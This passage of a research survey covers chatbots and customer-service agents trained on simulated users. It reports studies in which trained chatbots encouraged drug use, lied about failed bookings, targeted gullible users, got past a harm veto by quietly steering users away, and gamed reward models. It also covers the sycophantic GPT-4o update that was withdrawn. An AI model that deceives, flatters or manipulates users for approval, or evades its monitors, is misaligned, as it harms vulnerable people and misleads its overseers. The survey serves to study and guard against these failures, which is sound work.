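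A model fitted to this behavior can infer preference changes that didn't happen or miss ones that did. Suppose a service announces that it will learn from likes instead of listening time, and ratings rise by 80%. A preference-dynamics model that treats each like as a sign of enjoyment could infer that people's tastes have grown stronger, and the company would penalize its policy for the apparent shift. The model would miss a real change if someone came to love a kind of song but avoided clicking on it. Carroll and colleagues' penalized recommender also relies on a choice rule that doesn't hold when listeners choose with future recommendations in mind.

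A user simulator fitted to such data also describes behavior under the old recommender. If a new policy changes what people believe about the algorithm, they may click differently on the same songs. Cen and colleagues warn that engagement could rise in a test of a new algorithm because users like its suggestions less and are trying to correct it. A policy rewarded for clicks would then earn more reward by making suggestions that users want to correct.

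### Detecting drift and finding its cause

Companies often monitor *drift*, a change in the data that a model receives. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, distinguish performative drift, which a deployed model causes, from intrinsic drift, which has other causes. Common detectors don't separate the two. In their simulations, a detector that monitors the input data reliably detected all but the weakest performative drift, but it would also have reacted to intrinsic drift. Another detector, which tracks increases in error, missed the performative drift every time because the model's influence was making its predictions more accurate.

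Suppose average jazz listening rises from 1 hour to 1.5 hours after a service deploys a prediction of 1 hour. Listeners may have responded to the recommendations, or a popular film about jazz may have come out that month. Both explanations fit the records equally well, but the penalty would cover half an hour of caused change under the first and none under the second. If the service now predicts 1.5 hours, the first explanation implies a further rise to 1.75 hours and the second implies no further change.

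*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the performative-prediction framework of Perdomo and colleagues compares deployed models only with one another. It has no case in which the company deploys nothing, so the effect of deployment itself is undefined. A model that predicts zero hours of jazz can't stand in for that case, because a service using it would stop recommending jazz. A preference-shift penalty with a no-system baseline needs a comparison between deploying a model and deploying none.

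To find the cause of drift, a company has to vary its predictions deliberately. Gower-Winter and colleagues' detector divides cases into groups by one of their features. It gives one group a positive prediction and the other a negative one, regardless of the facts, and swaps the two after a fixed number of cases. If a group keeps growing whenever it gets the prediction that attracts more cases like it, the predictions are probably the cause, because an outside trend is unlikely to reverse at every swap.

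Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the detector on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. It found moderate and strong performative drift in most settings and raised false alarms in at most 20% of runs. It performed poorly when sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps, and it failed completely on a credit-card dataset in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. They found no real datasets with known performative drift, so they added artificial feedback to existing ones.

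The method disadvantages some of the people involved, since the company must knowingly give them wrong predictions. A lender, for example, might have to refuse good applicants. The researchers acknowledge that this may be infeasible or unethical. A milder experiment would randomly vary a feed between groups of people, although the comparison would be less reliable if the groups influenced each other, as in the case of contaminated baselines.

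Gower-Winter and colleagues also found that their detector has to work before the ordinary model brings the population to a stable state, because the data stop changing after that. In the jazz example, a company that began monitoring at t = 2 would see no drift, even though its recommendations were keeping average listening at twice the t = 0 level.

Even a detector that correctly attributes a change in the data to the model doesn't show whether anyone's preferences changed. It would give the same result for the listeners in Cen and colleagues' study, who rated more songs because they expected recommendations, as for listeners who had come to like different music.

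## Chatbots trained on feedback from simulated users

Chatbot users can often give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a developer can train the chatbot to get more approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this training with language models playing the users. The training objective had no preference-shift penalty, and each simulated user's preferences stayed fixed throughout a conversation. The chatbots learned to encourage drug use and lie about failed bookings because the simulated users rated such replies highly. It is much less clear how many real people would rate them highly.

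### How language models play the users

Each conversation starts from a situation that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote in advance. The team generated about 128,000 of them across four settings:

- In therapy talk, a user struggling with a habit such as gambling, drug use or theft confides in a therapy chatbot.
- In booking assistance, a user wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
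- In action advice, a user asks whether to do something risky, such as smoking or skipping medication.
- In political questions, a user asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that reveal their own.

Conversations in the booking assistance and action advice settings last two turns, so a language model also writes the user's next message. Between turns, another model predicts what the user does. In action advice, it rates from 1 to 5 how likely the user is to take the risky action, and the software converts the rating to a probability and randomly draws the outcome. The software then tells the simulated user what they decided and how it felt. In this setting, the risky action always feels good. This gives the user a new experience to react to but doesn't represent a lasting change in taste.

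Approval comes from a language model that reads the conversation and rates the chatbot's latest reply from 1 to 10. Its prompt describes what the user likes. In booking assistance, for example, the prompt says the user doesn't like errors. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives a 70% probability to a 9 and 30% to a 4, the reward is 7.5.

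The chatbot is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that has already had safety training. The same model does most of the simulating, but in action advice GPT-4o-mini predicts the user's decision and gives the ratings, because Williams and colleagues found Llama not realistic enough.

In each round of training, the software collects conversations with the current chatbot and labels the top-rated sixteenth as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. It then makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. The labels stand in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which Williams and colleagues didn't ask for directly because language models were very bad at following instructions to give them only occasionally.

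### What the chatbots learned

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behavior. The chatbots learned it within a few rounds, even though it often conflicted with their safety training, and it grew more extreme as training went on.

| Setting | Behavior learned | Average rating before training | Average rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Encouraging the harmful habit | 4.30 | 8.61 |
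| Booking assistance | Claiming that a failed booking succeeded | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action advice | Leaving out the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | Agreeing with even extreme views | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In one therapy conversation, the chatbot encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to take heroin before a food critic's visit. In an action-advice conversation, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of medication wouldn't make much difference.

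Some of this behavior carried over to other settings. The chatbot trained on action advice also lied about bookings, where its average rating rose from 2.91 before training to 7.68 after. Harmful behavior also emerged in three sizes of Gemma 2, another open model, and with a training method that uses only the best conversations.

### Targeting a small minority

Many people who tell a therapy chatbot about a habit probably want help stopping it rather than encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. *Gameable* users reward the chatbot for encouraging the habit, and the others reward it for telling them to stop. The chatbot also receives notes about each user, which simulate memory of earlier conversations. The notes describe gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

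Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, a restaurant owner asked for help with his temper. The chatbot suggested exploring the causes of his anger when the notes described him as open to feedback, but told him to yell at his staff and family more often when the notes described him as easily influenced.

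| Therapy chatbot | Average rating from gameable users | Average rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with 100% gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

A company that looked only at average ratings would see an improvement. In a population with 2% gameable users, the average rises from 6.74 to 7.13, and almost 90% of the gain comes from users who get appropriate advice.

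The ratings also suggest how strong a cue the chatbot needs. Compared with the original chatbot's advice, encouraging the habit raises the rating by about 4.3 points with a gameable user and lowers it by about 5.4 with any other user. It therefore raises the expected rating only if the probability that the user is gameable is above about 55%. When 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be about 61 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise the probability that far. The notes could be this informative because Claude wrote them to match each user's group.

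Follow-up experiments tested other cues, with half of the users gameable. The chatbot learned to recognize gameable users even when the only difference in the notes was a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. When the opening messages differed subtly or not at all, it relied more on the user's next message and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. But when half of users are gameable, a cue needs to be only about 1.25 times as common among them as among other users to be useful. These experiments therefore don't show that a chatbot could pick out a 2% minority from subtle hints.

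### Safety data, standard tests and a veto

To prevent the harmful behavior, Williams and colleagues first added examples from two public safety datasets to the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits. The effect of safety training may vary with the setting. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) states in its full title that the direction of the effect "depends on environment design".

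The safety data did improve the chatbot's scores on three standard tests, where lower scores are better. The first measures how much a user's suggestion changes the accuracy of the chatbot's answers to quiz questions. The second measures how much its feedback on a piece of work changes when users say they like, dislike or wrote the work. The third measures the share of unfinished sentences for which at least one of the chatbot's 25 completions is toxic.

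| Therapy chatbot | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxic completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Trained with 100% gameable users | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

In the tests, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users looked about as safe as the original. The one trained with safety data looked safer than the original, although it still encouraged harmful habits. None of the tests includes a request for advice about an addiction or notes describing a gullible user, so they are unlikely to trigger the harmful behavior.

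Language model judges could recognize overt harm in the training conversations, but they often missed subtler cases in booking assistance and action advice. Usually only the developer can run this check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not help much either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before each reply, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They also invented a scenario in which thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user. In 20 replies, the chatbot advised against the drug only once.

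The team's other remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini screened each conversation and removed any it rated harmful before the chatbot was trained on it. The team tried giving GPT-4o-mini a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. In another version, they used the vetoed conversations as negative examples in training instead of discarding them. The veto often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best.

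In booking assistance, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead. One user wanted tickets to *Swan Lake* but worried that ballet might be boring. The chatbot agreed that the ballet's slow pace might not suit everyone and suggested looking at other shows, without mentioning that the ticket system was down. This is harder to catch than a false confirmation, which users will complain about when they arrive without a ticket. A user persuaded not to go may never learn about the error.

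GPT-4o-mini was given the error messages, and its prompt explained that users couldn't see them and that hiding one was deceptive. It still missed the subtler behavior. Training then favored influence that the second model failed to detect, as with a preference-shift penalty.

The veto worked better in therapy talk and political questions, where it removed much of the harmful material. The chatbots still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained.

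### Exploiting a simulator or exploiting people

A user simulator may give a harmful reply a high rating. If real people would rate the reply just as highly, the simulator is accurate and the chatbot has learned to exploit people. The fault then lies in using immediate approval as the objective. If real people would rate the reply lower, the chatbot is exploiting the simulator, which has overestimated their rating.

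The two problems need different remedies. A more realistic simulator would reduce the overestimate, but it could make a chatbot better at exploiting people. Deployment would also expose an overestimate fairly soon, because ratings would be lower than predicted. Ratings would not expose exploitation, because they would be as high as the developer expected.

The lie about bookings would probably work on real people too. They can't see the error either, so they have no reason to give a low rating until they reach the restaurant. A preference-shift penalty would probably miss this lie, because the lie changes what people believe about their booking, not what they want.

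The other settings depend more on choices built into the simulation. In action advice, users give higher ratings partly because the risky action always feels good. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and a real gambler who lost money might be less grateful for the advice. In political questions, according to the prompt, users prefer replies that match their ideology. Many people do like agreement, but the prompt may exaggerate how much. One trained chatbot praised Stalin to a user who had asked about the use of force in politics, and some people who favor force would object to the praise.

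The evidence is weakest in therapy talk, where the rating prompt states that a gameable user wants the chatbot to affirm the habit. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can find and exploit such users, but not that they exist. The notes also don't match the ratings well, because they describe someone who is easy to convince, while the ratings reward only encouragement. A gullible person might accept good advice just as happily, and nothing in training would then favor harmful advice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but take it as a sign that the word "gullible" doesn't produce the result. The favorite-color experiment supports that narrower point.

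No real person rated the trained chatbots' replies. Language-model judges measured how harmful the replies were, not whether people would approve of them. Two pieces of indirect evidence suggest that the chatbots weren't just exploiting quirks of the simulator. The replies are recognizable flattery and lies, not strange text that only a language model would rate highly. Also, the chatbot trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings in action advice scored well in booking assistance too, where Llama gave the ratings. The two models could still make the same errors in predicting how people would respond.

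A direct test would have real people rate the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them, then rate them again after the consequences became clear. Researchers could do this fairly harmlessly with booking assistance, using an invented restaurant and explaining the experiment to participants afterward. They would also need to know what share of real users reward harmful advice and how well a chatbot could identify those users. Later studies of customer-service agents directly compare simulated users with real ones.

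Williams and colleagues reply that their simulation doesn't have to represent most people. They set out to show that the behavior can emerge in plausible situations, not how common it would be. They argue that it is enough for a small minority to reward harmful replies, and give several reasons why some people might:

- They like validation.
- They don't foresee the later harm.
- They can't see everything the chatbot did.
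- They deliberately want to encourage harmful behavior.

Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly training a chatbot on real users would be very expensive and might be unethical. They cite a study with real people in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can produce models that mislead their raters. Williams and colleagues expect ordinary users to be easier to exploit than paid raters, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge it.

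This defense is convincing for booking assistance, where nobody can see the error and the chatbot doesn't need to identify vulnerable users. In therapy talk, the defense requires that a minority of users reward harmful advice and that cues are strong enough for the chatbot to identify them, both of which the simulation assumes.

These questions also matter to other developers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a paper about misalignment among language models competing for audiences, points to a growing body of work suggesting that training on simulated users is promising.

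### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on a reward learned from real users' ratings. In its account of the update, OpenAI mentions neither simulated users nor a model of preference change. It says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

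The ratings were only part of the explanation. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the model's main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It doesn't report that the model singled out vulnerable users.

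OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release, but none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the A/B test was favorable. It later called this the wrong decision. Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm quickly.

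The approval in the A/B test suggests that the new reward at least partly matched what people would rate highly. The update therefore looks more like a case of exploiting people than of exploiting errors in a model of them. But OpenAI published no figures from the test, so outsiders can't tell whether most participants liked the model or a smaller group liked it very much. This sycophancy was also conspicuous enough for the company to notice within days, while harmful advice aimed at 2% of users could go unnoticed much longer.

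OpenAI promised several changes:

- treating problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
- adding sycophancy tests to its release process
- giving more weight to hands-on testing by experts
- letting some volunteers try certain updates early
- announcing even subtle updates and explaining their known limitations

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help against lies that people later discover, such as a false booking confirmation. It could also reward a chatbot for gradually changing what satisfies people, since longer horizons can make such influence optimal, as in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant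 increase in harm compared with one or two turns. But training was unstable at that length, so their result is weak evidence about what a chatbot would learn under a better training method.

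## Customer-service agents trained with simulated customers

Williams and colleagues' simulated users both talked to the chatbot and rated it, which makes it hard to tell errors in the conversation from errors in the rating. In some training methods for customer-service agents, a language model still plays the customer, but the reward comes from the company's records, which show, for example, whether the agent refunded the right order. None of this work uses a preference-shift penalty. The simulators predict what customers say, not how their preferences change. The overestimate here is an agent's success rate with simulated customers minus its success rate with real ones.

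### A predictable customer

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built about 20,000 practice tasks set in places such as shops, banks and travel agencies. Each task has a database, company rules that the database enforces, and a written description of what the customer wants, which is given to the language model playing the customer. The agent must find out what the customer wants by talking to them, then change the right records.

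When the conversation ends, software compares the database with a target copy. The agent succeeds only if the two match, apart from technical details such as timestamps. During training, the agent also loses points for any step that breaks a rule or moves the records further from the target.

To test whether an agent could exploit the simulated customer, the team trained Qwen-32B, an open language model, with another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the customer. They ran the customer at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0. *Temperature* (T) controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. The software raises each candidate word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1.0, the first word's probability rises to 99.9% at 0.1, so the customer gives nearly the same reply every time it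 gets the same message.

The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned more reward and learned faster. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench, a standard set of customer-service tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the low-temperature agent's score stayed high throughout training. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The high-temperature agent's score with GPT-4.1 held steady or rose, and finished higher than the low-temperature agent's.

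The simulated customer gave no ratings, so the agent couldn't have gained by flattering a judge. The same kind of database check scored the agent with both customers. The weakness therefore lay in the simulated customer's responses, which led to different conversations from those another customer would have had.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favorable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, but they show no conversations in which this happens. The higher training reward doesn't prove it, because a predictable customer is also easier to serve. The later decline in the agent's score with GPT-4.1 is better evidence of specialization, because the score would probably have leveled off if the agent had only run out of general lessons. Further training replaced some behavior that worked with both customers. Even so, the agent may have come to rely on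 DeepSeek's usual wording without ever extracting a hint.

GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so the test doesn't show how either agent would do with people. The main result in *LOGIGEN*, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench, has the same limitation because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing.

### How simulated customers differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with people on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In the study, 451 people in the United States played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. The people and the simulators talked to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

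The team's User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- **Communication style:** politeness, message length and similar features.
- **Information pattern:** how much customers reveal, and how early.
- **Clarification:** expressions of doubt or certainty, and questions.
- **Error reactions:** frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
- **Outcomes:** how closely the agent's success rate matches its rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty.
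- **Ratings:** how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent match people's.

The first four scores compare averages. For each feature, the researchers double the smaller value, divide by the sum of both values and multiply by 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7.

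The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared separate groups of participants with one another.

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reactions | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
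| Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

About two-thirds of the gap comes from style and ratings. The style score counts dashes, among other things, which an agent could hardly exploit, so a low index doesn't necessarily mean a simulator is easy to exploit.

The simulators were generally more cooperative than people and gave more information at the start. In one retail task, a person returning an air purifier gave just a name and ZIP code when asked for identification, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in ordinary chatbot conversations, where real users revealed 56% of their request in the first message and two newer language models playing users revealed 70% to 77%.

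The simulators also reacted mildly to errors. When the agent found the wrong flight reservation, a person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. On the same task, GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologized and asked the agent for help finding the right trip. Zhou and colleagues caution that they counted such reactions across all messages, including those that didn't follow an error.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models as simulators than with people. It was lower with four models trained to imitate users or human-like behavior, which the researchers attribute to difficulty following complex instructions.

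*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap for newer simulators, with success rates of 82.4% to 84.4%, compared with 63.6% with human customers. The paper gives the human rate as that of a GPT-5.5 agent, but Zhou and colleagues measured exactly the same rate with GPT-5.2. If both figures come from the same measurement, a better agent could explain part of the larger gap.

The participants were playing a role, and real customers with money at stake might be angrier or more persistent. The sample was mostly English-speaking, and the tasks covered only two industries.

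### What an agent could exploit

Zhou and colleagues didn't train an agent on their simulators, but their findings suggest several behaviors that training might favor.

Front-loading favors an agent that acts without asking questions. Suppose a hasty agent acts on the customer's first message. It succeeds 95% of the time if that message is complete and always fails if it isn't. A careful agent asks questions first and succeeds 80% of the time. If 90% of simulated customers give a complete first message, the hasty agent succeeds with about 86% of them, so training favors it. But if only 40% of real customers do, it succeeds with 38% of them.

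Simulated customers cooperate and react mildly, which favors guessing by the agent. An agent could suggest one order after another until the simulated customer, which has the written task, confirms the right one. Real customers may not remember the details, and some would give up after the third wrong guess. The database check wouldn't penalize the guesses as long as the agent changed no records.

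Inflated ratings can affect training only if they are part of the reward. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale, but rated its success at the task slightly lower. Training could exploit the inflated human-likeness ratings only if the inflation were larger for some behavior, such as a warm tone. The study reports average errors for a single agent, so it doesn't show whether the inflation varies with behavior.

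Replacing ratings with a database check prevents this problem, but the check often disagrees with people's judgments. Among conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, people judged 70.6% to be successful. Of those it marked as successes, people judged 33% to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An agent could therefore do well on the check and still leave many real customers dissatisfied. Known faults in the benchmark's tasks may explain some of the disagreement.

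### Varied and less helpful customers

Raising the temperature makes it harder for an agent to rely on exact wording, but the replies still come from the same model. If DeepSeek-V3.2 almost never forgets an order number, it will almost never forget one at a temperature of 1.0 either. Zeng and colleagues suggest using several underlying models, varied personalities, interruptions and harder tasks, but they tested only temperature.

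Training with several simulators would weaken tricks that work on only one of them. A trick that raises success by 20 points with just one of four simulators gains 5 points on average, while one that works equally well on all four still gains 20. Most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested made the agent's job easier than people did, so mixing them would probably leave much of that shared error.

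The choice of customer model can also have unpredictable effects. In an exploratory study, *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with either a smaller or a larger model as the customer. After four passes through the training data, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed, so agents don't always become more specialized to their own simulator as training goes on.

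The main experiment made customers less informative. Each sentence of a customer's reply had a 0%, 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with a note that it was inaudible. The customer's goals and knowledge stayed the same. The table shows success rates on τ²-bench and ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, for an agent based on a small language model.

| Customer in training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
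|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with masked replies didn't improve how well agents served such customers by more than the normal variation between runs. Neither did mixing masking levels or increasing the masking gradually. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a masked reply, but barely changed its success rate.

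One likely reason is that standard training gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, so it penalizes a useful question if the conversation fails. Bao and colleagues developed a method that has the agent record what it needs and what is missing, then compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. On ToolWOZ with 40% masking, the method raised an even smaller agent's success rate from 72.0% to 76.8%. The benefit of difficult customers may therefore depend on the training method. Unlike a reticent customer, a masked one believes it has already given the information.

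Asking a simulator to act more like a person can backfire. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

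### Simulators trained to resemble people

Another remedy is to train the simulator on human conversations. Phan and colleagues used such conversations, along with users' reports of why they sent each message. They also rewarded the simulator for showing 13 behaviors found in real users, such as gradually changing requirements or not answering clarifying questions.

They then trained agents with either this simulator or GPT-5.5 and tested them in eight environments with nine other simulated users. Agents trained with the new simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Even with GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5, they scored 31.1 compared with 26.9. This is good evidence that they depended less on one simulator's habits, but no people took part in these agent tests.

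Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a theoretical reason to calibrate simulators. They prove that, for a fixed policy,

|real score − simulated score| ≤ R × (Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ_{H−1})

Here H is the number of turns, R is the largest possible reward per turn, and δ measures how far the simulator's probabilities for the next reply differ from real users' at each turn. Early errors count more because they affect all later turns. If δ is the same at every turn, the limit is 28Rδ for 7 turns and 105Rδ for 14, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the limit.

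A δ that is small when measured before training may not stay small afterward, because the new agent leads people into different conversations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration may work poorly when the agent explores unfamiliar conversations.

They trained a small language model on math tutoring and document editing. They report that uncalibrated simulators tended to accept wrong answers or reveal the right one too early, both of which an agent can exploit. The editing score below measures how much the final text overlaps with a reference version.

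| Training | Math accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| With an uncalibrated simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| With a calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

The editing result is more striking because the agent performed worse after training with the uncalibrated simulator than it did with no training. Calibration improved the math result by 2.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

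The calibration data came from conversations in which a large language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user, although the paper describes calibration to human behavior. The same model played the user in the final tests and judged the math answers. The results therefore show that training helps more when the simulator resembles the user in the tests, but not how much calibration would help with people.

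### Gaming the reward for naturalness

A simulator trained to resemble people can itself exploit the measure of resemblance used to train it. Gul and colleagues trained a simulator by RL to convey a user's request fully while sounding natural. They first measured naturalness with a *discriminator*, a small model trained to distinguish real users' messages from simulated ones. They rewarded the simulator whenever the discriminator classified its messages as real. Within 75 training steps, the simulator had maximized this reward by writing much longer messages and having shorter conversations.

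The team then compared several rewards. A conversation passes their test if at least one of three detectors gives it a score of 50% or more for being human.

| Reward for naturalness | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% |
| Language model scoring naturalness from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Language model comparing with a real conversation | 24.5% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

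Three of the four rewards made the simulator less natural than it was with no naturalness reward. Retraining the discriminator worked much better because it kept learning to recognize the simulator's latest exploits.

The simulator already passed 68.2% of the time before RL, so RL produced only part of that success. On the strictest detector, which the team trained separately for each simulator, its average score fell from 25.3 before RL to 9.4 afterward, while real users scored 96.4. Although its pass rate rose, the simulator therefore became easier for a specialized detector to recognize. It still became more useful overall, as the share of conversations that were natural, complete and properly ended rose from 27.8% to 46.2%, compared with 80.2% for real users.

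This simulator learned from ordinary chatbot conversations, not customer service. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that such a simulator is hard to use on τ-bench because the tasks there have strict goals and long records of tool use, which open-ended chats lack. The paper suggests deploying the improved assistant, collecting new conversations with people and retraining the simulator on them. That would provide data on the situations the improved assistant creates, but the company would first have to expose some customers to it.

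Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. If conversations are independent, about 160 with people and 160 with a simulator would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 63.6% and 77.8%. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 4,000 of each. A company would also need to run such tests during training, because an agent like the low-temperature one in *LOGIGEN* can keep scoring well with the simulator it trains on while getting worse with other customers.

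## Assistants trained on role-played and data-trained simulated users

None of the studies of customer-service agents had people talk to the agents after training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a general-purpose chat assistant on different simulated users, then had 283 people talk to the trained copies and compare them. The training objective has no penalty for shifting users' preferences, and the simulators predict only what users write.

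### Four simulated users

All four simulators started from the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each conversation, they received a short summary of what a real user had wanted.

- The basic role-player follows instructions to act as a human user, stay vague at first and make occasional mistakes. Most earlier work used this kind of simulator.
- The role-player with real openings starts each conversation with a real user's first message and writes the rest itself.
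- The role-player with personas also starts with a real message, and takes on a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned to predict users' messages from about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, the public collection of chats with GPT models. It also learned when users stop. Its conversations start with a real message too.

The assistant was a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. After each simulated conversation of up to five turns, two other language models scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and their average score served as the reward. These judges were given the user's goal, which the assistant had to infer. Each training run included roughly 100,000 conversations, and only the simulator differed between runs.

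### What people preferred

Each participant picked a writing task, such as a blog post on learning a language, and worked on it for at least five turns with two unnamed assistants side by side. At every turn they chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on basic role-player vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
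| Trained on fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator vs. trained on basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The assistant trained on the basic role-player scored 88.5 out of 100 when tested with that role-player, compared with 68.5 for the untrained assistant. People found little difference in quality between the two.

The study didn't test the two more realistic role-players with people. The fine-tuned simulator differs from the basic one in having real opening messages and more realistic later ones, so the human results can't separate the two effects. In this format, an assistant often had to continue from its rival's reply, which limited what it could do over a whole conversation.

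### Benchmark results

Suh and colleagues tested all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. Each task has a checklist of about 11 requirements, and three language models not used in training voted on whether a reply met them. The assistant in the last row was trained without a simulator. It wrote single replies to real conversations, and the same two training judges evaluated them.

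| Training | Checklist items met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Real openings alone added 3.0 points, more than a third of the 7.9-point gap between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench's tasks also come from WildChat users, which somewhat favors the fine-tuned simulator. The gap was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not significant in math or coding. Since the participants did only writing tasks, their preference for the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator might have been weaker on other work.

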